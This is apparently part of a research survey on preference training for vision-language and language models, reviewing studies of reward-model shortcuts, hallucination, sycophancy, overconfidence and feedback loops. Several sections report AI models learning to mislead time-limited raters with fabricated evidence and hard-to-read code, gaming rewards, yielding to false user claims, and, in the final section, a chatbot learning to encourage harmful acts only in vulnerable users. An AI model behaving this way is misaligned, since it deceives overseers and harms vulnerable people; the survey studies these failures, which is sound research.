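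Suppose a model calls a yellow fire engine in a picture red. The vision encoder may have lost the colour because the fire engine is small and far away (*not seeing*), in which case enlarging that part of the picture should help. Or the encoder may have preserved the colour, so that a simple classifier could read "yellow" from its features, but the language model writes "red" because fire engines are usually described as red (*relying on typical descriptions*). Or the model may answer "yellow" to a neutral question but agree with a user who mentions "the red fire engine" (*yielding to the user*).

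These failures often occur together, because when the encoder has lost a detail, the model can rely only on the user's words and on what is usually true. But they call for different feedback. Song and colleagues found that preference training can improve the encoder slightly. To stop a model relying on what texts usually say, training needs pairs in which the better answer can be determined only from the image, and to stop it yielding to the user, training needs pairs in which the user is wrong about the image.

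### Labels that the text alone can predict

Raters look at the image when they compare two answers, but a reward model can learn to predict their choices from cues in the text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how much multimodal reward models depend on such cues. They trained three reward models, each on a different dataset, starting from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from all three datasets.

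RLHF-V is the only one of the datasets with human labels. It pairs a model's answers with people's corrections. The version in this experiment had 5,265 training prompts, up from 1,400 in the original. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged four answers to each prompt. POVID pairs a standard answer with a copy that has hallucinations deliberately added.

| Training data | Source of the preference | Accuracy on the same dataset | Same, with images hidden at test time | Average accuracy on the other two |
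|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V's judgement | 87.1% | 82.5% | 79.3% |
| POVID | Inserted errors | 100.0% | 98.8% | 53.9% |
| RLHF-V | People's corrections | 87.0% | 84.3% | 71.3% |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they had trained on and 68.1% on the others. Hiding the images at test time lowered accuracy on the training dataset by only 2.8 points, and reward models trained and tested without images still averaged 90.1% on it. The amount of data does not explain the poor transfer, because training on 3,000 prompts from VLFeedback instead of 79,000 left accuracy on the other two datasets almost unchanged, at 78.8%.

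A reward model may be accurate without images and still use them when it has them. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a text-only reward model on each dataset and split the unfamiliar test sets into pairs it judged correctly and pairs it got wrong. The ordinary reward model, which had the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points. When the wording favoured the worse answer, the ordinary model often scored that answer higher even with the image.

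Part of that gap would probably appear in any such comparison. Some pairs are hard for every reward model because the label is doubtful or the difference is very subtle, and the two models also started from the same weights. Comparing two separately trained multimodal models would show how much overlap in their mistakes is normal.

The errors inserted in POVID often added descriptive details unrelated to the question. A reward model can therefore learn to penalise irrelevant details whether or not they are true. This rule works perfectly on POVID but fails elsewhere. On RLHF-V, the model trained on POVID was right 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

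RLHF-V also has text cues, which is more surprising because its corrections leave most of an answer unchanged. A text-only reward model identified the corrected version 85.5% of the time. The corrected answer was longer in 67.8% of training pairs, but length explains little of this accuracy, which fell only slightly on test pairs balanced for length. Perhaps a person's wording stands out in a model's answer. A reward model can also learn which claims are often wrong without seeing the picture. For example, if a model often invents passers-by in street scenes, the reward model can learn to mark down every mention of a passer-by, including the correct ones.

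Failure to see image details does not seem to be the main reason models depend on text cues. Li and colleagues varied how many parts the model could divide an image into for closer inspection. More parts generally helped on unfamiliar data, but going from 6 to 12 barely reduced the dependence on text cues.

Changing the training weights helped more. Li and colleagues trained a text-only reward model alongside the multimodal one and multiplied each pair's loss by

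w = L_text / (L_text + L_multi),

where L_text and L_multi are the two models' losses on that pair. Suppose the text-only model gives the preferred answer a 95% chance of winning and the multimodal model gives it 90%. The weight is then 0.33. If they give it 20% and 50%, the weight is 0.70. A mislabelled pair that both models get equally wrong has a weight of 0.5, so the method does not simply favour the hardest pairs.

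Reweighting raised the reward models' average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also made the models better at choosing the best of 64 answers, as judged by GPT-4o. The ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V chose answers that scored 39.9 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, compared with 43.4 without selection. After reweighting, the chosen answers scored 44.5. Reweighting improved the result in all nine combinations of dataset and test, though sometimes only slightly.

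Learning from text is not always harmful. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that text-only preference data can improve a reward model's judgement of answers about images.

### DPO with the images removed

A policy trained with DPO can take the same shortcut. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs labelled by AI models, then repeated the training with every image removed from the pairs. They compared the two models on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open questions about images. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6 and decides whether it contains a hallucination. The two models scored about the same, and the one trained without images did slightly better, if anything. Most of this DPO run's effect on the score evidently did not require the images.

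The remedy is to add pairs in which only the image differs. Let q be the question, y_w the preferred answer, m_w the original image and m_l a degraded version of it. The additional loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|m_w, q)/π_ref(y_w|m_w, q)) − β log(π(y_w|m_l, q)/π_ref(y_w|m_l, q)) ).

The same answer appears on both sides of the comparison, so its length, tone and general plausibility give no advantage. If training multiplied the answer's probability by the same factor for both images, the two terms would cancel and the loss would stay at log 2, or about 0.69. The policy can reduce the loss only by favouring the answer more strongly when the image supports it.

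Wang and colleagues combine this loss with ordinary DPO and an "anchor", a term that helps keep the preferred answer's probability from falling below its level in the reference model. The table shows results for Bunny and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The last column comes from Object HalBench, where a program checks the objects named in a description against labels of what is in the picture.

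| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations | Descriptions with absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, original | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

Ordinary DPO had mixed effects and made LLaVA-1.5 hallucinate more often on MMHal-Bench. mDPO improved both models on every measure in the table. Experts who compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench judged those from mDPO to be as good or better on 89% of the questions. Without the image pairs, Bunny's score fell from 2.96 to 2.36, and without the anchor it fell to 2.50, so the image pairs contributed more.

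Models can also avoid hallucinations by mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER, the benchmark with detailed object labels, Bunny's descriptions covered 75.6% of labelled objects before mDPO training and 67.4% after. But mentioning fewer objects does not fully explain the drop in hallucinations, because LLaVA-1.5's coverage rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, while the share of its descriptions with hallucinations fell from 34.7% to 24.5%.

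Random crops of less than 20% of the original worked best as the degraded image. When Wang and colleagues used unrelated images instead, 40.7% of Bunny's descriptions mentioned absent objects, compared with 27.0% for the crops. An unrelated image makes the task too easy, because the model can reject an answer about two dogs for a photograph of an empty kitchen without counting dogs.

A different team, Li and colleagues, found the same problem in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) when they kept the image and changed the text. They trained a small reward head to score an image's own caption above another image's caption. The head reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark. Their analysis shows that such pairs mainly teach the head to detect whether a caption matches the image's topic, and an inaccurate caption can match it as well as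 an accurate one. The head learned more from captions with one altered fact, because the topic and most of the wording stayed the same.

Crops could introduce a shortcut of their own. A crop of less than a fifth of a picture is often recognisable as a crop, so the policy might learn to make any answer less probable when an image looks unusually close up. Wang and colleagues did not test for this directly, but the gains on uncropped images suggest that the policy learned something more useful than this shortcut.

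### What feedback has achieved

Human comparisons alone did not reduce hallucination in LLaVA-RLHF. Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination, choosing questions on which an earlier version of LLaVA had hallucinated. The GPT-4 judge in their tests could not process images, so it received a list of the objects in the picture and a human-written answer. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality and also uses GPT-4 as the judge.

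| Training | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 1.3 | 81.0 |
| Further supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 86.3 |
| Ordinary RLHF after that | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| RLHF with extra facts for the reward model | 2.1 | 94.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing without making them more faithful to the image. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to write longer answers, which raised its reward. When the reward model also received captions or written explanations for the images, the hallucination score improved. The full method also penalized wrong answers and length, so the added text may not account for all of the improvement.

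Sun and colleagues report a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench, but the comparison is with other models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, more than half of the rise in score from 1.3 to 2.1 came from supervised fine-tuning on human-annotated questions and captions. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on this benchmark.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to recognise a grounded answer. In the photograph, an airport sign reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The model trained with RLHF answers that the airport is George Bush Intercontinental and that the sign gives its name. Sun and colleagues present this answer as more helpful than the plainer ones before it. The name may be right, but Houston has more than one airport, and the reference answer mentions only the welcome message. The model probably got the name from texts about Houston.

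In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was unreliable at detecting hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the benchmark's image descriptions are incomplete. Sun and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases, but they checked this on only two models' answers. Yu and colleagues had human annotators mark the hallucinations in 146 answers from each model. The annotators found at least one hallucination in 80.8% of the original LLaVA's answers and 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's.

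The headline result for RLHF-V is a 34.8% relative reduction in hallucination. This figure covers only answers that mention objects wrongly, which fell from 49 to 32 of the 146 answers (33.6% to 21.9%). The starting model was Muffin, whose language model has 13 billion parameters. Before learning from the corrections, it was also fine-tuned on VQAv2, a collection of short questions about images with human answers. The table shows the results of the two steps separately for each type of hallucination.

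| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, original | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| VQAv2 and human corrections | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

The share of answers with any hallucination fell by about a quarter, and half of that fall came from VQAv2. VQAv2 also accounted for most of the fall in wrong numbers. The corrections appear to account for all of the improvement on objects and positions.

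The improvement for the same model is much larger on Object HalBench, where the share of descriptions that mention absent objects fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, a relative reduction of 76%. The benchmark checks only common objects in long descriptions, whereas the human evaluation covers more kinds of error and many short questions. Either figure alone would be misleading about how much the corrections helped.

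The model learned more from each correction than from each comparison of whole answers. Yu and colleagues trained the same starting model on each kind of feedback, and about 200 corrections produced a hallucination rate similar to that from 2,200 comparisons about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF. Their modified form of DPO, which gives corrected passages five times the weight of unchanged ones, added little. It left hallucinations in 55.5% of answers, compared with 57.5% for ordinary DPO on the same corrections.

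Yu and colleagues also tested whether models rely on what usually appears in a scene, such as a person in a street. For living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, they took the ten most common objects and measured how often each model wrongly mentioned them, both in all pictures and in pictures of that scene. The rate was higher in the matching scenes by 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.2 for LLaVA-RLHF, 5.0 for GPT-4V and only 1.7 for RLHF-V. The researchers conclude that corrections teach a model how far it can reasonably generalise.

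The relative increases give less support to this conclusion. Averaged over the four scenes, RLHF-V's error rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6% and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 21.8% to 31.0%, so familiar scenes raised both rates by about 43%. RLHF-V still made far fewer mistakes of every kind, which matters most to users. Without figures for Muffin, we cannot tell from this test how much the corrections changed the effect of familiar scenes.

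In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used their human comparisons to train LLaVA-OneVision, another model with 7 billion parameters. They report a 19.5% increase in conversational ability and a 60% improvement in safety. Neither figure measures grounding, because a model can converse better or refuse more harmful requests without using the image any more than before.

Some of the project's methods should help ground answers in the image. Raters scored how faithful each answer was to the image and explained their choices, and the reward model learned to write a critique before scoring. Other methods could teach the model to rely on cues in the text instead. When all the answers to a question were good, annotators created a rejected one by inserting errors, much as in POVID. Training also gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in reward. If a text cue produced the gap, this weighting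 would strengthen the cue's influence, whereas the weighting in *The Devil Is in the Details* would weaken it. Training a reward model on these pairs without the images would show how serious the risk is.

Newer models still benefit from preference pairs about hallucination. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), one round of DPO on pairs of the policy's own outputs reduced the share of captions that mention objects missing from the image by 3 to 6 percentage points, without lowering question-answering scores. Automatic checks labelled the pairs, so the result supports preference training on fresh outputs but is not evidence about human raters.

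### When the user describes the image wrongly

Twelve of the questions on MMHal-Bench refer to something that is not in the picture, such as the rider of a parked motorcycle. On these questions, Bunny scored 0.83 out of 6 before preference training, 1.50 after ordinary DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Wang and colleagues show an example in which the DPO-trained model accepts the false description. Bunny already accepted false descriptions before DPO, which slightly reduced the problem.

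Cropping may explain why the image pairs worked so well here. If a question asks what colour the dog's collar is and the crop removes the dog, the question has a false premise. The additional loss then makes the usual answer, "the collar is blue", less probable for the cropped image. This trains the model not to answer as if the dog were there, even though nobody wrote false-premise questions for this purpose.

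Cropping has the opposite effect when training treats the text as correct. A crop can remove an object that the answer mentions, which teaches the model to describe objects that aren't in the image. Yu and colleagues stopped using random crops in ordinary training for this reason. With cropping, 59.6% of their model's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 55.5% without it.

A low score on false-premise questions is not enough to show sycophancy. A model that describes the rider of an empty, parked motorcycle may be deferring to the user, or may never have checked the image for a rider. Researchers can separate the two by first asking a neutral question, such as whether anyone is on the motorcycle. If the model correctly answers no but describes a rider once the user mentions one, it is deferring to the user. The main evaluations of LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and mDPO do not include this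 comparison.

They therefore cannot show whether models are more sycophantic about images than about text. They might be, because a user's claim may outweigh the encoder's evidence about a detail when that evidence is weak, and a rater who does not look closely may reward an answer that confirms the claim. Video could make both problems worse, since the decisive detail may be visible for only a moment. But a clear picture gives the model direct evidence against a false claim, which it often lacks when the claim concerns a fact about the world. A fair test would present the same fact in a picture or video and in a written description, and add the same false claim to both.

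Tests of finished models also cannot show whether preference training causes visual sycophancy, because pretraining or supervised fine-tuning could be responsible instead. Bunny's scores compare one model before and after DPO, and they are evidence against DPO as the source in that case, but they come from only twelve questions and a small model trained on AI-generated labels. To establish the cause, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same images and questions, using labels that favour agreeing with the user for one copy and labels that favour answers matching the image for the other.

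## Learning to convince raters rather than to be right

A rater can check a description of a photograph by looking at the photograph. Checking an argument about a long story, or a program that solves a hard problem, takes much longer, and a rater who runs out of time has to judge the answer by how convincing it looks. Wrong answers that look right then earn the same reward as right ones, and the policy can learn to produce more of them without anyone intending it.

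Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. Training could raise it to 72% by making 80% of the answers right. It could also raise it to 72% with accuracy still at 50%, by making the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 64% of them. The approval rate alone does not show which happened, and on hard questions a model may learn to argue more convincingly more easily than it learns to answer correctly.

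### One wrong answer, three possible causes

A tenant asks whether she can leave early and keep her deposit under her 40-page lease. She cannot, but the trained model's answer is that she can.

Raters may prefer a wrong answer because it is reassuring, even though they suspect it is wrong, as can happen with sycophancy. If raters have this bias, developers can instruct them to put accuracy first, or subtract a penalty from the reward for such answers.

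The cause may instead be overoptimisation. In that case, raters would have rejected the answer, but the reward model gives a high score to anything that cites clause numbers. Having raters compare the policy's new outputs would correct the reward model.

In the third case, raters want the correct answer but cannot tell which one it is. The model quotes clause 14, which allows early departure, and omits clause 31, which forfeits the deposit. Raters with only three minutes never reach clause 31. Telling them to value accuracy doesn't help, because they already do. Collecting new comparisons could make matters worse by training the reward model on additional wrong answers that raters found convincing and labelled as good. These raters need a way to find clause 31, such as more time, legal training or a search tool.

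### How raters' judgement changed after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks whose correct answers they could establish independently. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

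The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the team set the reward to 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and raters' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

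The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer, and the students had ten minutes to judge a program. Neither group knew whether the model had produced the work before or after RLHF, and both earned more money for correct judgements. After RLHF, approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
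|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the failed questions cannot explain the rise. In the first setting, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes for both versions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not trying less hard. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, which rules out a few gullible people driving the averages.

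Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's inventions more believable. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer with fabricated statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The earlier model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which revealed that its argument was flawed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their logical errors were subtler.

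The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, a program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem was easy to read and passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness. Accuracy improved, and accepted errors rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. The effect therefore requires a reward that favours wrong answers that look right, and PPO alone does not produce it.

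### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The policy received only the opening of the passage, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these excerpts lacked enough information to answer the question. A policy trained this way can seldom learn to be right, and it is not penalised for inventing a quotation.

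The critics first reproduced the original result for the Chatbot Arena reward, which rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test does not support this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell during training, so the new model or the new prompts must also have mattered. They also did not repeat the human study, which would be needed to show whether a policy with near-chance accuracy was still writing more convincing arguments.

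According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters cannot read everything either. This reply is only partly convincing. A hurried rater can still look up a quotation in the passage, whereas the reward model had nothing to check it against. Hiding most of the passage from the policy also does not imitate any limitation of the rater.

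Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, but they expect its flaws to matter less than those in the reading task. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain some of the unreadable programs.

The human measurements are still valid, and they show that people accepted more wrong answers after training. A policy can therefore learn to mislead people from a judge that cannot check its claims. The experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens when the policy has the information it needs to answer correctly. The size of the effect could also depend on the model. A larger model might argue better for its wrong answers but would also give fewer of them, and neither team tested which matters more. Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task, so their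 results do not show how much extra time would help raters.

### Confidence that exceeds accuracy

Raters who cannot check an answer may take its confidence as a sign that it is right. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.20. Confidence can mean either the probability the model assigns to an answer or the figure it states when asked.

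Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated in the first sense, but later training makes them less so. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites several earlier studies for this pattern, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and reports it in six newer open models. On MMLU, calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Most of the increase came from post-training and a smaller part from the chat format.

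These comparisons cover all of post-training, not just preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages in one family of Mistral models. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated.

The reweighting formula suggests how training can make a model overconfident even if no rater likes confident wording. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70% on each of 100 questions and is right on 70. If the reward model scores the favoured answer 0.5 higher than the alternative every time, training at β = 0.1 raises that answer's probability to 99.7%, but the model is still right on only 70 questions.

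Stated confidence is closer to persuasion. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. Fein and colleagues similarly found that admitting uncertainty lowered the scores of correct answers. Preference data rarely include explicit confidence scores, so this bias may come from raters' liking for assertive wording or from pretraining.

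The effect on trained models is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but for Llama 3 8B it lowered calibration error on most of their datasets. On school mathematics with written reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus error, which is close to 100% both before and after, so the error fell because accuracy rose while confidence barely changed.

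The prompts in ordinary PPO did not ask the model to state its confidence. When the team added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, calibration did get worse on most datasets. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering common-sense questions without written reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.8% | 0.208 |
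| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 |
| The same, with a retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 77.1% | 0.121 |
| The same, with an adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 77.0% | 0.046 |

The last two rows are the team's remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on answers that people chose and to low confidence on answers they rejected. PPO-C removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adds 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5) to the reward. Here r is the answer's score, r̄ is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At 90% stated confidence, an answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 below average loses 0.8.

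Both remedies use the reward model's score for an answer in place of its correctness, so a convincing wrong answer would still get a higher reward for expressing confidence. They also did little to help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one was 59% after fine-tuning, 56% with PPO-M and 58% with PPO-C, while guessing would give 50%. Most of the improvement on these questions came from lowering confidence in general.

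Rewards based on known answers avoid the first problem. The Brier score, for example, penalises a model by the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it always states 60% confidence, and 0.40 if it always states 100%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after training with a penalty for overconfident errors, most of the remaining errors came with low stated confidence, and reasoning accuracy did not fall.

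Leading models were still badly overconfident on hard questions in early 2026. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very difficult questions, figures credited to Scale AI and dated 18 February give calibration errors of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49% for GPT-5 Pro, with accuracy between 32% and 46%. Some of the apparent error may come from the benchmark, since an outside review suggested that around 30% of its text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. The figures also don't isolate the effect of human feedback. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) still treated overconfidence in reasoning models as a problem to solve, and reported that an extra fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

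### Details in images that raters do not check

Long image descriptions are like the reading task in that hurried raters are unlikely to check every detail. Even researchers can miss an unsupported detail, as LLaVA-RLHF's developers did with the name of the Houston airport.

An image generator asked for a chessboard ready for play might produce an attractive board with seven squares on each side. A rater who wanted a usable board would reject it after counting the squares. This differs from a taste for polish, where the rater would notice the missing squares and choose the picture anyway. Counting takes only seconds, so a checklist might be enough to catch this error. Errors in wiring diagrams and anatomical drawings take time or expertise to find, as they do in Wen and colleagues' programs.

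Wen and colleagues tested only text and code. The evaluations of LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V counted hallucinations but did not measure how often hurried raters accepted them before and after training. None of these studies is a controlled test of persuasion with images. To run one, researchers could collect image descriptions from before and after RLHF, all with errors that untimed annotators had found. They could then give raters one minute to judge the descriptions and compare how many they accepted from each set.

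### Helping raters check

Wen and colleagues list four ways a language model can help a rater: splitting a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer, and debating it with another model. They note that most studies did not measure how well these methods work against subtle, misleading errors. They also cite conflicting results on debate. Parrish and colleagues found that two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues found that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

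A critic is useful if it helps raters tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. Suppose raters accept 70% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so right answers get almost no extra reward. If a critic flags 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and raters reject everything it flags, they accept 56% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 30. If the critic flagged both kinds equally often, the gap would shrink. Developers who train a critic on raters' approval also risk teaching it to write convincing criticisms of right answers.

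A tool can also fail once the policy adapts to it. Wen and colleagues' raters could run their own tests on each program, but the trained policy's incorrect programs often passed all of them. Using the full set of tests as the reward improved correctness. In Chandna and colleagues' replication, accuracy rose from near chance to 72%, and most of the gain came from restoring the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This is the clearest measured benefit of better access to evidence in these experiments, although it came from giving the passage to models rather than to human raters.

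Wen and colleagues tried to detect errors from the model's internal activations using a probe. The probe had scored 99.3% at detecting flaws deliberately planted in another model's programs, where guessing scores 50%, but it did little better than guessing on the programs written after ordinary RLHF.

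## Loops across training rounds, users and model generations

Most of the experiments described so far followed a single training run. Commercial developers train one version after another. Each version's outputs can influence the next through new comparisons, users' ratings, or reused text and images, so a bias that stays small in one run can grow over several.

Researchers can show experimentally that such a loop changes a model, for example by training copies that differ only in how much users' ratings count. They can also start from a model that already behaves oddly and search its training for the cause. This can identify a likely cause, but it is hard to confirm because several things have usually changed at once.

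### Repeated rounds of comparison

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran the between-rounds loop about once a week, updating the reward model and the policy with new comparisons. They also trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only early data and the other using a mixture that included outputs from later models. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture, so the benefit did not come from more data.

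Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2, a chat model it released in 2023. It warned that a reward model quickly loses accuracy when the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Fresh comparisons correct the reward model's scores for these new kinds of answers.

Repeated training rounds can also undo earlier gains. Llama 2's third round trained only on answers from the round before, and the model became worse at writing rhyming lines. In later rounds, the team included the best answers from all earlier versions.

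Repeated rounds, like a smaller β, can also amplify a bias that raters share. Each new round of comparisons then contains less evidence about answers without that bias. When a policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, 42% of the pairs sampled from it contain one answer that agrees and one that corrects the claim. At 98% agreement, only 4% of pairs do. If developers told raters at that point to put accuracy first, the raters would seldom see a correction they could choose. Keeping older pairs, or instructing the model to write some corrections, would help.

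### Training on users' reactions

Users' ratings cost a developer little and come from the people the model is meant to serve. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how these ratings change a model at Meta, whose chatbot lets users mark a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

The team trained a reward model to predict these reactions from a million messages, choosing the data so that 10% had a heart. They combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on feedback from expert annotators. They then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that differed only in the weight of the Love reward, and randomly assigned real users to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

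| Weight of the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

This is the clearest evidence from real users that training on their reactions changes a model's behaviour, because only the weight differed. The largest gain was about 280 extra hearts per million responses. Nearly all responses still received no reaction, so the result is weak evidence of what most users thought of the change.

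The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of their answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Goodbyes became more common because they were associated with hearts in the training data. Users often give a heart as they close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, for example to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

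Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the Love reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions. The Love reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers.

The experiment covers one round of the loop, because the team did not train a new reward model on reactions to the changed versions. A second round might have corrected the goodbyes, since users would presumably give few hearts to a chatbot that says goodbye mid-conversation. It would probably have strengthened the cheerful tone, which users seem to like.

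### Learning which users to manipulate

Repeated training on user ratings can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran many rounds in which language models simulated users talking to the current model and rating its messages, and those ratings were used to train the next version.

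In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Short background descriptions portrayed some users as vulnerable, meaning gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Vulnerable users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and the others did so when it gave sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise everyone else properly.

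The majority's ratings may not prevent this, because the policy can respond differently to each prompt. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, encouragement earns −0.96 on average, and training suppresses it. But if prompts contain clues about the user, the policy can encourage only the vulnerable users, earning +1 from them without losing reward from the others. This happened even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

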